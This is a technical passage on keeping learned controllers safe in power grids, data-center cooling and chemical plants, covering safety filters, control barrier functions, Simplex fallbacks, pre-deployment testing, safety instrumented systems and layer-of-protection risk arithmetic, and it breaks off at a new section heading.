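In June 2022, violent storms put 16 transmission lines and other equipment out of service in part of Ohio's grid. The grid operator PJM ordered the utility American Electric Power to disconnect some customers before another failure could set off a series of outages. PJM's tools and procedures are designed for one possible failure and one overloaded element at a time, but here staff had to consider ten possible failures and several overloads. Researchers later combined an optimization program, which finds how much demand to cut, with a learned grouping method that suggests which local circuits to disconnect. The combined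 method passed its tests, but according to Walter and colleagues, operators would still have to verify each plan before PJM sent it to a utility, which they would normally have time to do.

HADREC, a project led by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, dealt with fast-moving grid emergencies. After a short circuit on a hot day, thousands of air-conditioner motors can stall. Stalled motors draw a large current, which keeps the voltage low, and that can make more motors stall. Conventional relays disconnect a fixed amount of demand if the voltage stays too low for a set time. They are fast and predictable, but engineers choose the amounts in advance for a few standard cases, so the relays may cut off too many customers or too few.

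The HADREC researchers trained a policy to decide, several times a second, how much demand to cut at each location. The reward penalized both low voltage and every megawatt cut. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested the policy on standard simulated grids with 39 and 300 connection points. Their paper, *Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Load Shedding for Emergency Voltage Control*, reports that the method trained faster than another common reinforcement-learning algorithm and performed well under conditions not in the training set.

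All of these results come from simulation, and this case is hard to simulate well. The outcome depends on how many air conditioners are running and how each one behaves at low voltage, which grid operators know only roughly. ERCOT lists learning how demand behaves during disturbances as a separate possible use of machine learning. Real short circuits of this kind are also rare, so even a long trial in shadow mode might include only a few. Because no operator could step in within a second or two, a utility would need to be confident in the policy before connecting it, or limit it to adjusting the settings of conventional relays ahead of time.

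### Contests in line switching

Operators can also relieve an overloaded line by changing the route that power takes. Power divides among all available paths according to how strongly each opposes the flow. Suppose a short route with a limit of 500 MW and a long route together carry 900 MW, with 600 MW on the short route and 300 MW on the long one. An operator might change the split to 480 and 420 MW by connecting the lines differently inside a substation. This costs almost nothing, whereas the usual alternative is to pay a cheap plant to produce less and an expensive one to produce more.

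Substation connections are hard to optimize because they can be arranged in so many ways. A substation with two main conductors and eight connected lines or generators has 128 possible arrangements, and ten such substations have about 10<sup>21</sup> combinations. Operators know a few useful ones from experience, and conventional optimization is too slow to check every combination.

Since 2019, RTE, the company that runs France's transmission grid, and its research partners have held contests called Learning to Run a Power Network to test whether learned controllers can do better. Entrants' software runs a simulated grid in five-minute steps and loses if there is a blackout. An overloaded line disconnects after a short time, and its power moves to other lines, which may then overload as well. In one of the 2020 contests, a simulated opponent also disconnected lines without warning.

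*Winning the L2RPN Challenge* (2021), by Yoon, Hong and colleagues, describes a winning controller with a simple strategy. It did nothing until a line came close to its limit and then chose a new arrangement of the connections. Other strong entries used learning to shorten the list of options, then tested the remaining ones in the contest's simulator before acting. This approach would suit advisory use on a real grid, because operators could check a short list of suggestions with the tools they already use to calculate the effect of a proposed switching action.

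The contests did not control any real equipment. They also simplified the job, since causing a blackout only lowered a contestant's score. The main lesson for real grids is that learned controllers can find useful switching actions among a huge number of possibilities. An average score doesn't measure how often they would suggest a bad one. A controller that handles 99 difficult days cheaply and blacks out the grid on the hundredth could still score well against a cautious one that spends more every day.

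### Why operators want more automation and are slow to accept it

One reason to automate grid control rooms is the amount of information operators must handle. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) write in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* that a major disturbance can set off hundreds or even thousands of alarms. Operators have to work out which few matter while doing several related tasks with different deadlines, using tools that mostly do not share their results. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, also gave data overload and operator strain as reasons for studying machine learning. As wind, solar and battery capacity grows, conditions change faster and fewer days resemble past ones.

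This supports some uses of machine learning much more than others. A tool that groups 500 alarms and points to the line that probably caused them saves time, and an operator can check its answer. Cassiadoro and colleagues also recommend at least partly automating dull, repetitive tasks, because people make mistakes when they are bored. The support is much weaker for a tool that disconnects a city district. Grids already have automatic relays for the fastest emergencies, so a learned controller should be compared with a relay, which has the advantage that engineers can test every setting.

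NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, published a white paper on machine learning in real-time operations in September 2024. According to ERCOT, the paper observes that adoption across the industry ranges from minimal to full integration. ERCOT attributes its own slow progress partly to models whose reasoning its engineers can't follow. Operators hesitate to act on an unexplained recommendation, especially when it contradicts their experience. Some methods estimate how much each input contributed to a forecast. These could help an operator notice, for instance, that a low demand forecast depends on one faulty temperature reading, but they cannot confirm that the forecast is right.

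ERCOT's other reasons are more practical. Much of its data is incomplete, inconsistent or scattered across systems, and few of its staff are trained in machine learning. NERC's security standards make it hard to use cloud computing for critical systems, and a model that begins to influence important decisions may need the same protection and backup as the control system. Data quality may matter most. ERCOT found that most pricing errors in its real-time market came from bad input to the dispatch software, and that some could go unnoticed for more than six months. A learned controller that used the same data would have the same problem, and its errors might be harder to trace.

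Cassiadoro and colleagues write that control-room staff will accept a new tool only if it solves a real problem, is accurate, gives a clear message and works around the clock, and if operators can take manual control when it fails. Taking manual control is fairly easy with a demand forecast, because staff can switch to another forecast or add a few thousand megawatts by hand. Operators cannot usefully take over from an emergency controller that acts within a second during the emergency itself, so its safety has to come from the limits and tests that engineers apply beforehand.

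## Software limits that check each action before it is carried out

Software between a learned controller and the plant, called a safety filter, can check each proposed action and block or change unsafe ones. It matters most where operators have no time to step in, as in emergency load shedding. The simplest filters check whether a value is within a fixed range. Stronger ones predict what the plant will do next, so they also depend on a model of the plant and on more sensors.

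### Ranges and rate limits

Software can enforce a fixed range, like the bounds on Big West Oil's setpoints, by refusing any value outside it or sending the nearest permitted one. This check needs no model, and an engineer can test it completely, but it covers only one value at a time. In the Google and Trane trials, the controller could choose up to three chillers and as few as one condenser-water pump. Each number is within its own range, but one pump might not supply three chillers with enough water. Engineers have to write separate rules for such combinations.

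A rate limit caps how far a value may move in one step. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) describes limits on a control signal's size and rate as a common practical requirement. If a valve may move only 5 percentage points a minute, a faulty jump from 40% to 90% takes ten minutes, which gives alarms time to trigger and operators time to respond. But the limit also slows correct responses. If a pump fails and a cooling valve has to open by 30 points, the move takes six minutes. Engineers can reduce this problem by limiting the rate in only one direction, so that a steam valve, for example, opens slowly but can close at once.

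### Rejection and correction

Ranges and rate limits usually ignore the state of the plant. A 5-point rise in a tank's level is harmless when the tank is half empty but dangerous when it is nearly full. A predictive filter forecasts the result of each action and rejects any it predicts would break a limit. BCOOLER's filter worked this way and added an extra margin where its networks' predictions differed. Google's data-center system checked each action both in the cloud and on site.

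After a rejection, the plant still needs a command. BCOOLER could take the next best of its candidates, but many trained policies output only one action. For these, a corrective filter looks for the nearest action that passes:

minimize (corrected action − proposed action)², subject to the predicted state staying within its limits

The learned controller keeps as much of its decision as the limits allow.

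### The control barrier function

Checking only whether the next state is within its limits can let a plant approach a limit too fast to stop. A control barrier function makes the plant slow down as it gets closer. Engineers choose a function h that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. For a tank with a limit of 90%, h can be the remaining margin, 90 minus the level. Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath (2020), in *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function*, give a rule for one time step that amounts to

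h<sub>next</sub> ≥ (1 − γ) × h<sub>now</sub>

The margin may shrink by at most a fraction γ per step. (Reinforcement learning uses the same letter for the discount factor, which is unrelated.)

Suppose the level is 80%, which is 10 points below the limit, and γ is 0.2. This margin must still be at least 8 points after the next step, so the level may rise by at most 2 points. If the learned controller proposes a rise of 5 points, the filter reduces it to 2. At 82%, the margin is 8 points, so the level may then rise by at most 1.6 points.

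*Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) gives a short proof that this keeps the level from crossing 90%. After n steps, the margin is at least (1 − γ)<sup>n</sup> times its starting value, so it can shrink toward zero but never become negative.

γ determines how early the filter intervenes. With γ = 1, the rule requires only that the next level not exceed 90%, so the tank could rise by 10 points in one step. With γ close to 0, the filter intervenes even when the tank is far from full. Zeng and colleagues point out that a small γ is safer but may leave no action that satisfies the rule.

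*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a system stays inside a region if it never moves outward at the edge. Some later methods did not let the margin shrink anywhere in the region, which would forbid any rise in the tank's level, even at 20% full. The modern rule allows fast changes far from the limit and also helps the plant recover from disturbances. If a disturbance pushes the level to 92%, h is −2 and must rise to at least −1.6, so the level has to fall to 91.6% or lower.

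### What a wrong sensor does to the guarantee

The proof assumes that the filter can predict how each action changes the level. Suppose the learned controller sets the inflow, and the filter predicts the change in level by subtracting the measured outflow from the inflow. The outflow sensor reads 10 points per step, but the true outflow is 7. To limit the rise to 2 points, the filter allows an inflow of 12. The level actually rises by 12 − 7 = 5 points, which the filter was supposed to prevent.

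If the sensor stays wrong and the controller always asks for more inflow than the filter allows, the error builds up.

| Step | Level with a correct outflow sensor | Level when the sensor reads 3 points too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 82.0% | 85.0% |
| 2 | 83.6% | 89.0% |
| 3 | 84.9% | 92.2% |
| 5 | 86.7% | 96.8% |
| 8 | 88.3% | Overflow |

The level sensor is correct throughout, so the filter allows less inflow at each step, but it never subtracts the 3 points needed to offset the prediction error. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) proves the general result that, with a bounded prediction error, the guarantee covers only a region larger than the safe one. In the tank, this region extends past the limit by the error divided by γ, or 3 / 0.2 = 15 points. The rule therefore guarantees only that the level will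 stay below 105%, but the tank overflows at 100%.

Engineers can allow for sensor error by requiring h<sub>next</sub> ≥ 0.8 × h<sub>now</sub> + 3. This protects the tank from an error of up to 3 points but reduces its usable capacity. When the sensor is correct, the margin settles at no less than 15 points (0.8 × 15 + 3 = 15), so the tank can no longer stay above 75%. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies the same idea to systems in which software has to estimate the state. Its method keeps the estimate inside a region chosen so that the true state is also safe. Both methods require engineers to know how large the error can get.

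### A corrective filter for data-center cooling

In *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Wang, Cao and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore tested a corrective filter on simulated data halls. A learned controller set the temperature and flow of the cold air every 15 minutes and kept learning while it ran the hall, which had to stay at or below 32 °C. In early tests, the only safeguard was a reward penalty for overheating, which the controller could learn from only after the hall had overheated. The controller broke the limit more than 1,000 times in 50 days, sometimes by over 15 °C.

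The team first trained the controller to imitate a conventional one, which reduced its early mistakes. It then added a filter that predicts the hall's temperature from the conservation of energy. In the simplest version,

hall temperature = supply-air temperature + server heat / (constant × airflow)

Suppose the servers warm the air by 120/m °C, where m is the airflow in kg/s. The controller proposes supplying air at 20 °C and 8 kg/s, which would bring the hall to 35 °C. The nearest action that meets the 32 °C limit is about 19.1 °C and 9.3 kg/s. This calculation treats a change of 1 °C as equal to a change of 1 kg/s, so the nearest action is not necessarily the cheapest.

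The physical equation mattered because records of safe operation contain no overheating. A neural network trained on such records predicted unsafe conditions badly. Its average error fell below 0.5 °C only when the team trained it on random actions, including unsafe ones that no operator would want to try in a data center. The safe records were enough to fit the physical model's one constant. A version of that model that followed the temperature through each 15-minute period had an average error below 0.9 °C.

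The team then ran the simulation with server loads from a real data center.

| Controller | Total power | Violations | Median violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 110.7 kW | Not reported | Not reported |
| Learned, penalty only | 79.5 kW | 3,446 | 4.5 °C |
| Learned, with filter | 81.3 kW | 42 | 0.7 °C |
| Learned, with filter that assumes the fastest past rise in load | 82.2 kW | 18 | 0.3 °C |

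The most cautious filter prevented more than 99% of the violations, though not all, and used about 3% more power than the unfiltered controller. That is a good trade, but the test was fairly easy because it included few load patterns that the filter could not predict. The team had six days of load data, used the first four to find the fastest rise in load, and repeated the other two for the test.

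The 26% power saving over conventional control is less convincing. The conventional controller only held the hall at a target temperature and did not optimize energy use. In an earlier test, much of the learned controller's saving came from simulated server fans slowing down in colder air, so the result depends on how accurately the simulator models those fans.

The first versions of the filter also assumed that the air in the hall was evenly mixed. For halls with hot spots, the team built another version and tested it on a detailed airflow simulation of 299 servers. It used about 14% less power than PID control and, in its more accurate form, almost always stayed within its limit.

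A filter may protect only some of the controller's goals. In *District Cooling System Control for Providing Operating Reserve*, Yu, Hui and colleagues (2021) designed one for a simulated cooling network with a commitment to cut its power use when the grid needed support. The filter enforced the power limits, while the reward covered the comfort of people in the buildings. This division makes sense if missing the power commitment does more harm than letting the buildings get warm.

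### Switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture replaces the learned controller entirely when letting it continue would be unsafe. It has three parts: a high-performance controller that engineers cannot fully verify, a simpler one that they trust, and a monitor that switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture's original purpose was to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software safely while it runs.

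Sha explains in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* why these checks can work even if nobody can tell whether a complex controller's command is correct. The monitor only has to check whether the plant would stay within its stability margin after the command, and it rejects any command that might take the plant outside it. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex normal flight controller and a backup that uses control laws from the older 747. The aircraft should always fly within the range that the backup can handle.

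The monitor has to switch to the fallback controller before the limit is reached, and how early depends on how fast the fallback can act. Suppose a tank's level must stay at or below 90%. The fallback controller closes the inlet valve, which takes two steps, and the level can rise by 4 percentage points in each. The fallback can keep the level within the limit only if it takes over at 82% or lower. If the level is 80% and the learned controller proposes an action that would raise it by 5 points, the monitor has to switch before that action is carried out. Otherwise the level would rise to 85%, and it could reach 93% before the valve closed.

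Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, describe the trade-off in estimating the region from which the fallback controller can recover. Overestimating the region is unsafe, but underestimating it makes the monitor switch to the fallback earlier than necessary, so the better controller is used less. They did most of the calculation in advance and tested the method on a mobile robot. The monitor's decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands.

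Several fallbacks in industrial plants switch later than the kind of monitor Sha describes. Google's data-center system and BCOOLER returned to conventional control after a measurement had crossed a limit. Switching this late is reasonable where a few minutes of slightly warm water do little harm, but not where crossing the limit once could cause an accident. Wang and colleagues compared their filter with a controller that switched only after the hall had passed 32 °C. In 50 simulated days, the late switch allowed hundreds of violations, while the filter allowed five. They called the late switch "Simplex", but a monitor of the kind Sha describes would have switched earlier.

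Sha also requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, that the simple controller always runs on time, and that it works correctly under every fault the designers considered. The first two requirements matter for Yokogawa's newest control system because it reportedly runs learned policies in the same controller as the ordinary loops. Engineers would need to show that a crash or a slow calculation in the learned part cannot stop those loops.

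### Testing a controller before deployment

Filters and fallbacks act while the controller is running. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for deciding beforehand whether to connect a trained controller to the plant. The test has three possible results: deploy, do not deploy, or abstain. If it abstains, the plant stays on PID or model predictive control.

The plant's engineers first write a "contract" that lists the conditions the controller must handle, such as sensor noise and delays, and sets how often it may fail. In the experiments, 70% of the conditions were normal and 30% were stressful. A controller failed under a condition if its combined score for limit violations, worst-case results and recovery time was below 0.8. It counted as unsafe if it failed under more than 5% of the conditions.

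DEPLOY-RL then simulates the controller under about 150 conditions, mostly near the border between success and failure, where each run adds the most information. A neural network turns the results into a risk estimate. Since the network may be too optimistic, the method compares its estimates with known results for 500 other controllers. This gives a correction q, large enough to cover the network's underestimates for about 90% of them. The decision rule is

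- deploy if risk + q ≤ 5%
- do not deploy if risk > 5%
- otherwise abstain.

For example, if q is 2 percentage points, the method approves a controller when its estimated risk is 2%, abstains when it is 4% and rejects the controller when it is 8%.

The team tested DEPLOY-RL on a simulated paper machine and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant with 52 measurements and 12 adjustable inputs. On average, 4.4% of the controllers it approved were unsafe, and it gave a definite answer for 88.6% of all controllers. The best alternative had 8.6% false approvals and gave a definite answer for 79.8%. Without the option to abstain, DEPLOY-RL's false approvals rose to 16.4%. Its false approval rate was higher on the chemical plant (5.1%) than on the paper machine (3.7%).

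The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results. It means that a controller has at most a 10% probability of being both unsafe and approved. If the method approved 40 of 100 candidates, 10 of those 40 could be unsafe without violating the guarantee. The contract also counts a controller as safe if it fails under up to 5% of the conditions.

The guarantee also assumes that the candidate comes from the same population as the 500 comparison controllers. That excludes a controller picked for looking best among many attempts, which is a natural way to choose one. It also excludes a controller whose training process keeps changing, so BCOOLER, with its daily retraining and repeated software fixes, would probably not qualify. The comparison results must come from fresh test conditions, and the network that estimates risk must not change after training. A plant would also have to train several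 hundred other controllers to judge the one it wants to use.

Above all, the guarantee applies only if the simulator and the contract describe the real plant. False approvals rose to 7.2% when conditions differed from the contract by 10%, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. Regular recalibration lowered the rate at 30% to 9.2%. All these results come from simulation, and at Darmstadt the simulator had errors that the team discovered only on the real network. Jang and colleagues recommend also checking the simulator against the plant and running the controller in shadow mode.

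### How software limits fail

Writing a correct limit can be harder than enforcing it. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the main challenge as finding a barrier function that the available actions can always satisfy. A 90% limit for the tank may be impossible to enforce if a surge from another pipe raises the level by 3 points a step, even with the inlet closed and the drain fully open. At 80%, the rule with γ = 0.2 allows a rise of only 2 points, so no action passes. With γ = 0.4, the rule allows the first 3-point rise, but at 83% it allows only 2.8. To stay within the limit during a surge of up to four steps, the tank has to start at 78% or lower, whatever the value of γ.

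When no action passes the check, the software still has to send a command. It can repeat the last one, choose the action with the smallest predicted violation, or switch to the fallback controller, as BCOOLER did when its constraints conflicted. In the tank, repeating the last command could mean leaving the inlet open during the surge. Engineers need to choose the response in advance, both for this case and because a corrective filter may not finish its calculation in time, which also leaves the software without an approved command.

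A frozen sensor can be worse than an inaccurate one. If the level reading sticks at 80%, the filter will let the tank fill by another 2 points at every step, because the level always appears to be 10 points below the 90% limit. The tank reaches 90% after five steps and starts to overflow after ten. A second software check on the same reading would not help, which is one reason for independent shutdown hardware.

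Some harmful actions break no limit, such as the constant chiller switching in the simulation by Wong and colleagues. Trimming the tank's inflow could also overfill a vessel upstream if the filter has no limit for that vessel. Small fluctuations near the edge of the safe region can make a filter's constraint switch on and off repeatedly, and Jäger and colleagues warn that the resulting rapid changes in commands wear out actuators.

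The handover to a fallback controller can create a new disturbance. Suppose a learned controller holds a valve at 50% while an idle PID controller keeps adding up the error between its own setpoint and the measured temperature. When the PID controller takes over, its output may be 80%, and the valve jumps by 30 percentage points. MathWorks, which sells control-design software, describes a standard remedy called bumpless transfer. The waiting PID controller adjusts its stored error so that its output follows the active command, and it then starts from 50%. This suits a routine switch, but in an emergency 50% may be the wrong position, and the fallback may have to move the valve at once.

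The fallback also has to suit the plant's condition at the time of the switch. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a system responds, so the original fallback may no longer work. If the tank's inlet valve sticks open, a fallback that relies on closing it cannot stop the level from rising, however early the monitor switches.

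## Safety instrumented systems and what they can and cannot catch

A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves, so it can shut down a process even if the learned controller, its software limits and its fallback controller have all failed. It works well against dangers that engineers foresaw and can measure, but less well if the learned controller triggers it more often than they planned or causes harm without crossing a limit.

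### One function, from sensor to valve

Suppose steam heats a closed reactor. The ordinary control system holds the pressure near 6 bar. If the pressure rises, an alarm sounds at 8 bar, a safety function cuts off the steam at 9 bar, and a relief valve opens at 10 bar, the vessel's design limit.

A pressure sensor that the control system does not use sends its reading to a logic solver, a computer built for safety functions. At 9 bar the logic solver switches off the signal that holds a shutoff valve open, and a spring closes the valve. The shutoff valve is on the same steam pipe as the control valve, so it stops the steam even if a learned controller holds the control valve fully open. It stays closed until an operator resets it.

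The shutoff valve also closes if the power fails or a wire breaks. Many faults therefore cause an unnecessary shutdown, which is expensive but usually safe. The dangerous faults are the ones nobody notices, such as a sensor stuck at 6 bar or a valve that has corroded open.

A safety instrumented function doesn't have to forecast what the plant will do, as a predictive safety filter does, but it must act fast enough. Suppose the shutoff valve takes three seconds to close and the pressure has never risen faster than 0.2 bar per second. A trip (an automatic shutdown) at 9 bar then stops the rise at about 9.6 bar. If a learned controller opens the steam valve more abruptly than operators did and the pressure rises by 0.5 bar per second, the pressure would reach 10.5 bar unless the relief valve opened. Whenever a new controller can move the process faster, engineers need to either recheck the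 trip or limit how quickly the controller may open the steam valve.

### Safety integrity levels and proof tests

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. IEC 61511 applies it to plants that make products such as chemicals, fuels and paper, and to non-nuclear power stations. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety — Safety Instrumented Systems for the Process Industry Sector* (2009) is the Indian edition of the 2003 text of IEC 61511. It requires a hazard and risk assessment before engineers specify a safety system, and covers everything from the sensor to the final valve. BSI's *Functional safety* (2017) records that a newer text replaced the 2003 version in Europe in 2017.

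Both standards grade safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL. *Process safety SIL based systems*, from the industrial gas company BOC, explains that the safety function is what the system does and the SIL is how well it does it. For a function that rarely has to act, the SIL depends on the probability that it fails when needed.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Demands missed |
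|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

For functions that act often or continuously, engineers measure reliability by the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead, according to the UK safety regulator HSE. IEC 61508 places a function in this group if it faces more than one demand a year.

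The probability depends heavily on proof testing, in which staff regularly check that the whole function still works. If dangerous faults that nobody notices occur at a rate λ per year, and staff test every T years, the average probability of failure is roughly

λ × T / 2

because a fault stays hidden for half the interval on average. Suppose the valve develops 0.0065 such faults a year, the sensor 0.003 and the logic solver 0.0005, a total of 0.01. With a yearly test, the probability of failure is 0.005, which is within SIL 2. If the plant tests only every four years, it rises to 0.02 and the function drops to SIL 1, although no equipment has changed. Since most of the faults are in the valve, a test that checks only the computer would miss them.

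Proof tests find parts that have worn out or broken. They are much less useful against design mistakes, such as a wrong limit or a software bug, which identical logic solvers would all share. The standards therefore also regulate how engineers specify, write and check the software.

### Why the safety system has to be separate

A fault in the control system can raise the pressure in a reactor. If the same computer also ran the trip, that fault could disable the protection at the same time. HSE recommends physical separation, independent utilities and maintenance, and different kinds of technology, such as a mechanical relief valve behind an electronic trip.

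Yokogawa's *CENTUM VP* brochure describes a safety control station that is a separate unit from the station running the ordinary loops, conforms to IEC 61508 and can reach SIL 3. Yokogawa's new learned control function reportedly runs in the ordinary station, so a crash there should not prevent a safety trip. Operators can monitor both stations from the same screens, so engineers have to make sure that nothing on the ordinary side, including a learned controller, can change a trip setting.

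The Buncefield fuel depot in England had weak separation between its safety and control systems when a gasoline tank overflowed in December 2005 and the vapor exploded. A chart of the accident's causes from JRC, the European Commission's research centre, lists safety alarms that ran on the operational control system. It also records that the company that installed and maintained the overfill device did not understand that the device's design was unsuitable for independent protection. UK guidance written afterwards, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, has appendices on automatic overfill protection and on working out how much protection a tank needs.

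### How the layers multiply

Engineers often work that out with layer of protection analysis. Purdue University's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511 1* reproduces the standard's diagram of the layers. They run from process design, ordinary control and alarms, through shutdown systems and equipment that limits the damage, to emergency response by the plant and the community. For one kind of accident, the analyst estimates how often something starts it and multiplies by the probability that each layer fails:

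accidents a year = dangerous deviations a year × P(alarm response fails) × P(shutdown fails) × P(relief valve fails)

The figures below are for a hypothetical plant. The target is at most 10<sup>−5</sup> accidents a year, or one in 100,000 years.

| | Conventional control | Learned controller, ten times as many deviations | The same, and operators no longer respond in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous deviations a year | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
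| Alarm response fails | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Shutdown function fails | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Relief valve fails | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Accidents a year | 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| Target met? | Yes | Yes | No |

The plant can tolerate a controller that causes ten times as many deviations, because its risk was originally a factor of 20 below the target. It misses the target only if the change also removes a layer of protection. This is plausible, because the automation that causes the deviations may also leave operators less prepared to handle them. The shutdown function would then have to act about once a year, the limit for low-demand mode in IEC 61508, instead of once a century.

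To get back to 10<sup>−5</sup>, engineers would have to cut the shutdown function's probability of failure from 0.005 to 0.001, the border of SIL 3. This might take a second valve and more frequent tests. Narrowing the controller's permitted range or changing the process may be cheaper. If the reactor were heated with steam too cool to raise its pressure above 8 bar, no controller could overpressurize it by heating. IEC 61511 generally ranks this kind of inherently safe design above added protection.

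### What to assume about a learned controller

The weakest number in the table is the rate of dangerous deviations. IEC 61511 sets a minimum failure rate that an analyst may assume for an ordinary control system. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, a paper from HSE, gives this minimum as 10<sup>−5</sup> dangerous failures an hour, or about 0.09 a year. Even for a learned controller with a perfect record, an analyst therefore can't assume failures are rarer than about one in 11 years. But the true rate can be higher than the minimum, and an analyst who enters 0.1 a year for a controller that really fails once a year will underestimate the risk tenfold.

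Chambers estimates human errors by multiplying the chance of a mistake by the number of opportunities. If staff pick the wrong tank once in 200 fills and there are 50 fills a year, the result is 0.25 errors a year. A controller that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year. To keep dangerous deviations to 0.1 a year, no more than about one decision in a million can cause one. A trial of a few months is far too short to confirm that rate.

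A plant can still check the assumed rate of dangerous deviations during operation. If the true rate were 0.1 a year, the chance of two or more in the first year would be only about 0.5%, so two would be a good reason to switch the controller off and redo the analysis. Staff should count deviations that alarms or trips stopped, because waiting for accidents would take far too long.

The learned controller is also only one of several possible causes of an accident. Chambers writes that a scenario typically has three to five credible causes, and that some analysts assess just one, or assess each separately and use the worst. Suppose the learned controller contributes 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup> accidents a year, a blocked outlet 4 × 10<sup>−6</sup> and operator error 3 × 10<sup>−6</sup>. Each is below the target, but their total of 1.2 × 10<sup>−5</sup> exceeds it.

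### Shared sensors and bypassed trips

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently, so Chambers (2016) makes independence one of the rules of the method. In the later paper's fuel-tank example, the high-level alarm uses the same gauge that operators use to fill the tank, so if the gauge sticks, the operators get a wrong reading and the alarm fails too. The gauge also does not meet the safety standard, so the analyst is not allowed to assume that the alarm fails less than one time in ten.

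A shared sensor can do more damage to the reactor's figures than a bad controller. Suppose the control system, the alarm and the trip all use one pressure sensor, and a fault in it causes 5% of the original 0.1 deviations a year. In those cases the alarm and the trip both fail, and only the relief valve is left:

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5 × 10<sup>−5</sup>

This is a hundred times the original risk, and it comes from one failure in twenty. Developers of learned controllers are tempted to share the trip's sensors because they usually want more measurements. If a controller took its pressure reading from the trip's sensor, and that sensor read 3.5 bar too low, the controller would hold the true pressure at 9.5 bar while the reading stayed at 6, and the trip would not activate. Engineers may let a controller read a safety sensor for comparison, but the controller should not depend on that sensor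 alone.

Staff sometimes bypass a trip to test or repair a sensor without stopping the plant, and the trip gives no protection during that time. If the reactor's trip is bypassed for 1% of the year, or about 88 hours, its overall probability of failure rises from 0.005 to about 0.015. CISA lists bypasses of safety processes among the main risks of adding AI to industrial systems. A sensible precaution is to return to the conventional controller whenever a trip is bypassed, so that the plant does not run its least predictable controller without that layer of protection.

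### Harm inside the limits

Engineers design each safety function for one specific hazardous event, so a hazard missing from their assessment has no trip. Chambers notes that the list of causes from a hazard study may be incomplete. Such a study also reflects how people expected to run the plant, and a learned controller may run it differently, as the one at Yokkaichi did.

Suppose a reactor's main known danger is overheating, so it has a trip that cuts off the steam at 120 °C. A learned controller lowers the operating temperature from 90 °C to 70 °C to save steam. At 70 °C the reaction is slow, and unreacted material builds up. When something later warms the reactor, all of it reacts at once. The trip cuts off the steam, but by then the reaction makes enough heat to sustain itself. A minimum temperature limit would have prevented this, but nobody set one because operators had never run the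 reactor that cold.

CISA recommends updating a plant's existing safety procedures to cover the new ways an AI system can fail. For a learned controller, this means repeating the hazard study, this time starting from what could happen if the controller chose any permitted combination of settings, including ones no operator would choose.

A controller can also damage equipment slowly without exceeding any trip limit. If it swings a vessel between 60 and 85 °C forty times a day, the vessel may never reach its 90 °C trip, but the repeated expansion can crack a weld after a few years. Inspections and limits on the number of cycles protect against this better than another trip would.

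### When stopping is itself the harm

IEC 61508 defines a safety function as one that achieves or maintains a safe state. A chemical plant usually has such a state, with the feeds closed, the heat off and the pressure released. Some reactors still need cooling for hours after they stop, but engineers can design for that.

Even there, a shutdown carries some risk. Sudden cooling can damage equipment, and restarting takes the plant through conditions in which it rarely operates. Suppose one restart in 10,000 leads to a serious accident. With the learned controller and no operator response, the reactor trips about once a year, so restarts after successful trips add 10<sup>−4</sup> accidents a year, twice the risk from overpressure in the same case.

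In a data center, a trip can protect a chiller from damage, but the servers keep producing heat. Staff can shut down the servers to save them, but this interrupts service. On a power grid, the last resort is load shedding, which cuts off customers, including some who may need power for medical equipment. For both, the better protection is usually to keep running in a simpler way, with a fallback controller, spare machines and reserves.

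The standards fit these cases less well. They define harm as injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment, so an outage counts as harm only if it causes one of these. CISA points out that each infrastructure sector has its own safety states and procedures, so a grid operator cannot simply copy a chemical plant's trips.

A shutdown that makes one site safe can disturb the wider system it is connected to. Suppose ten power plants of 300 MW use the same learned controller, and a faulty update makes all ten trip within a minute. Each plant's safety system has worked correctly, but the grid has lost 3,000 MW. If the grid operator holds reserves for a sudden loss of only 1,500 MW, it may have to cut customers off. Layer of protection analysis at each plant would miss this risk because it treats a successful trip as a safe outcome. Suppliers can reduce the risk by updating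 one site at a time and waiting between updates.

### Whether a safety function can use machine learning

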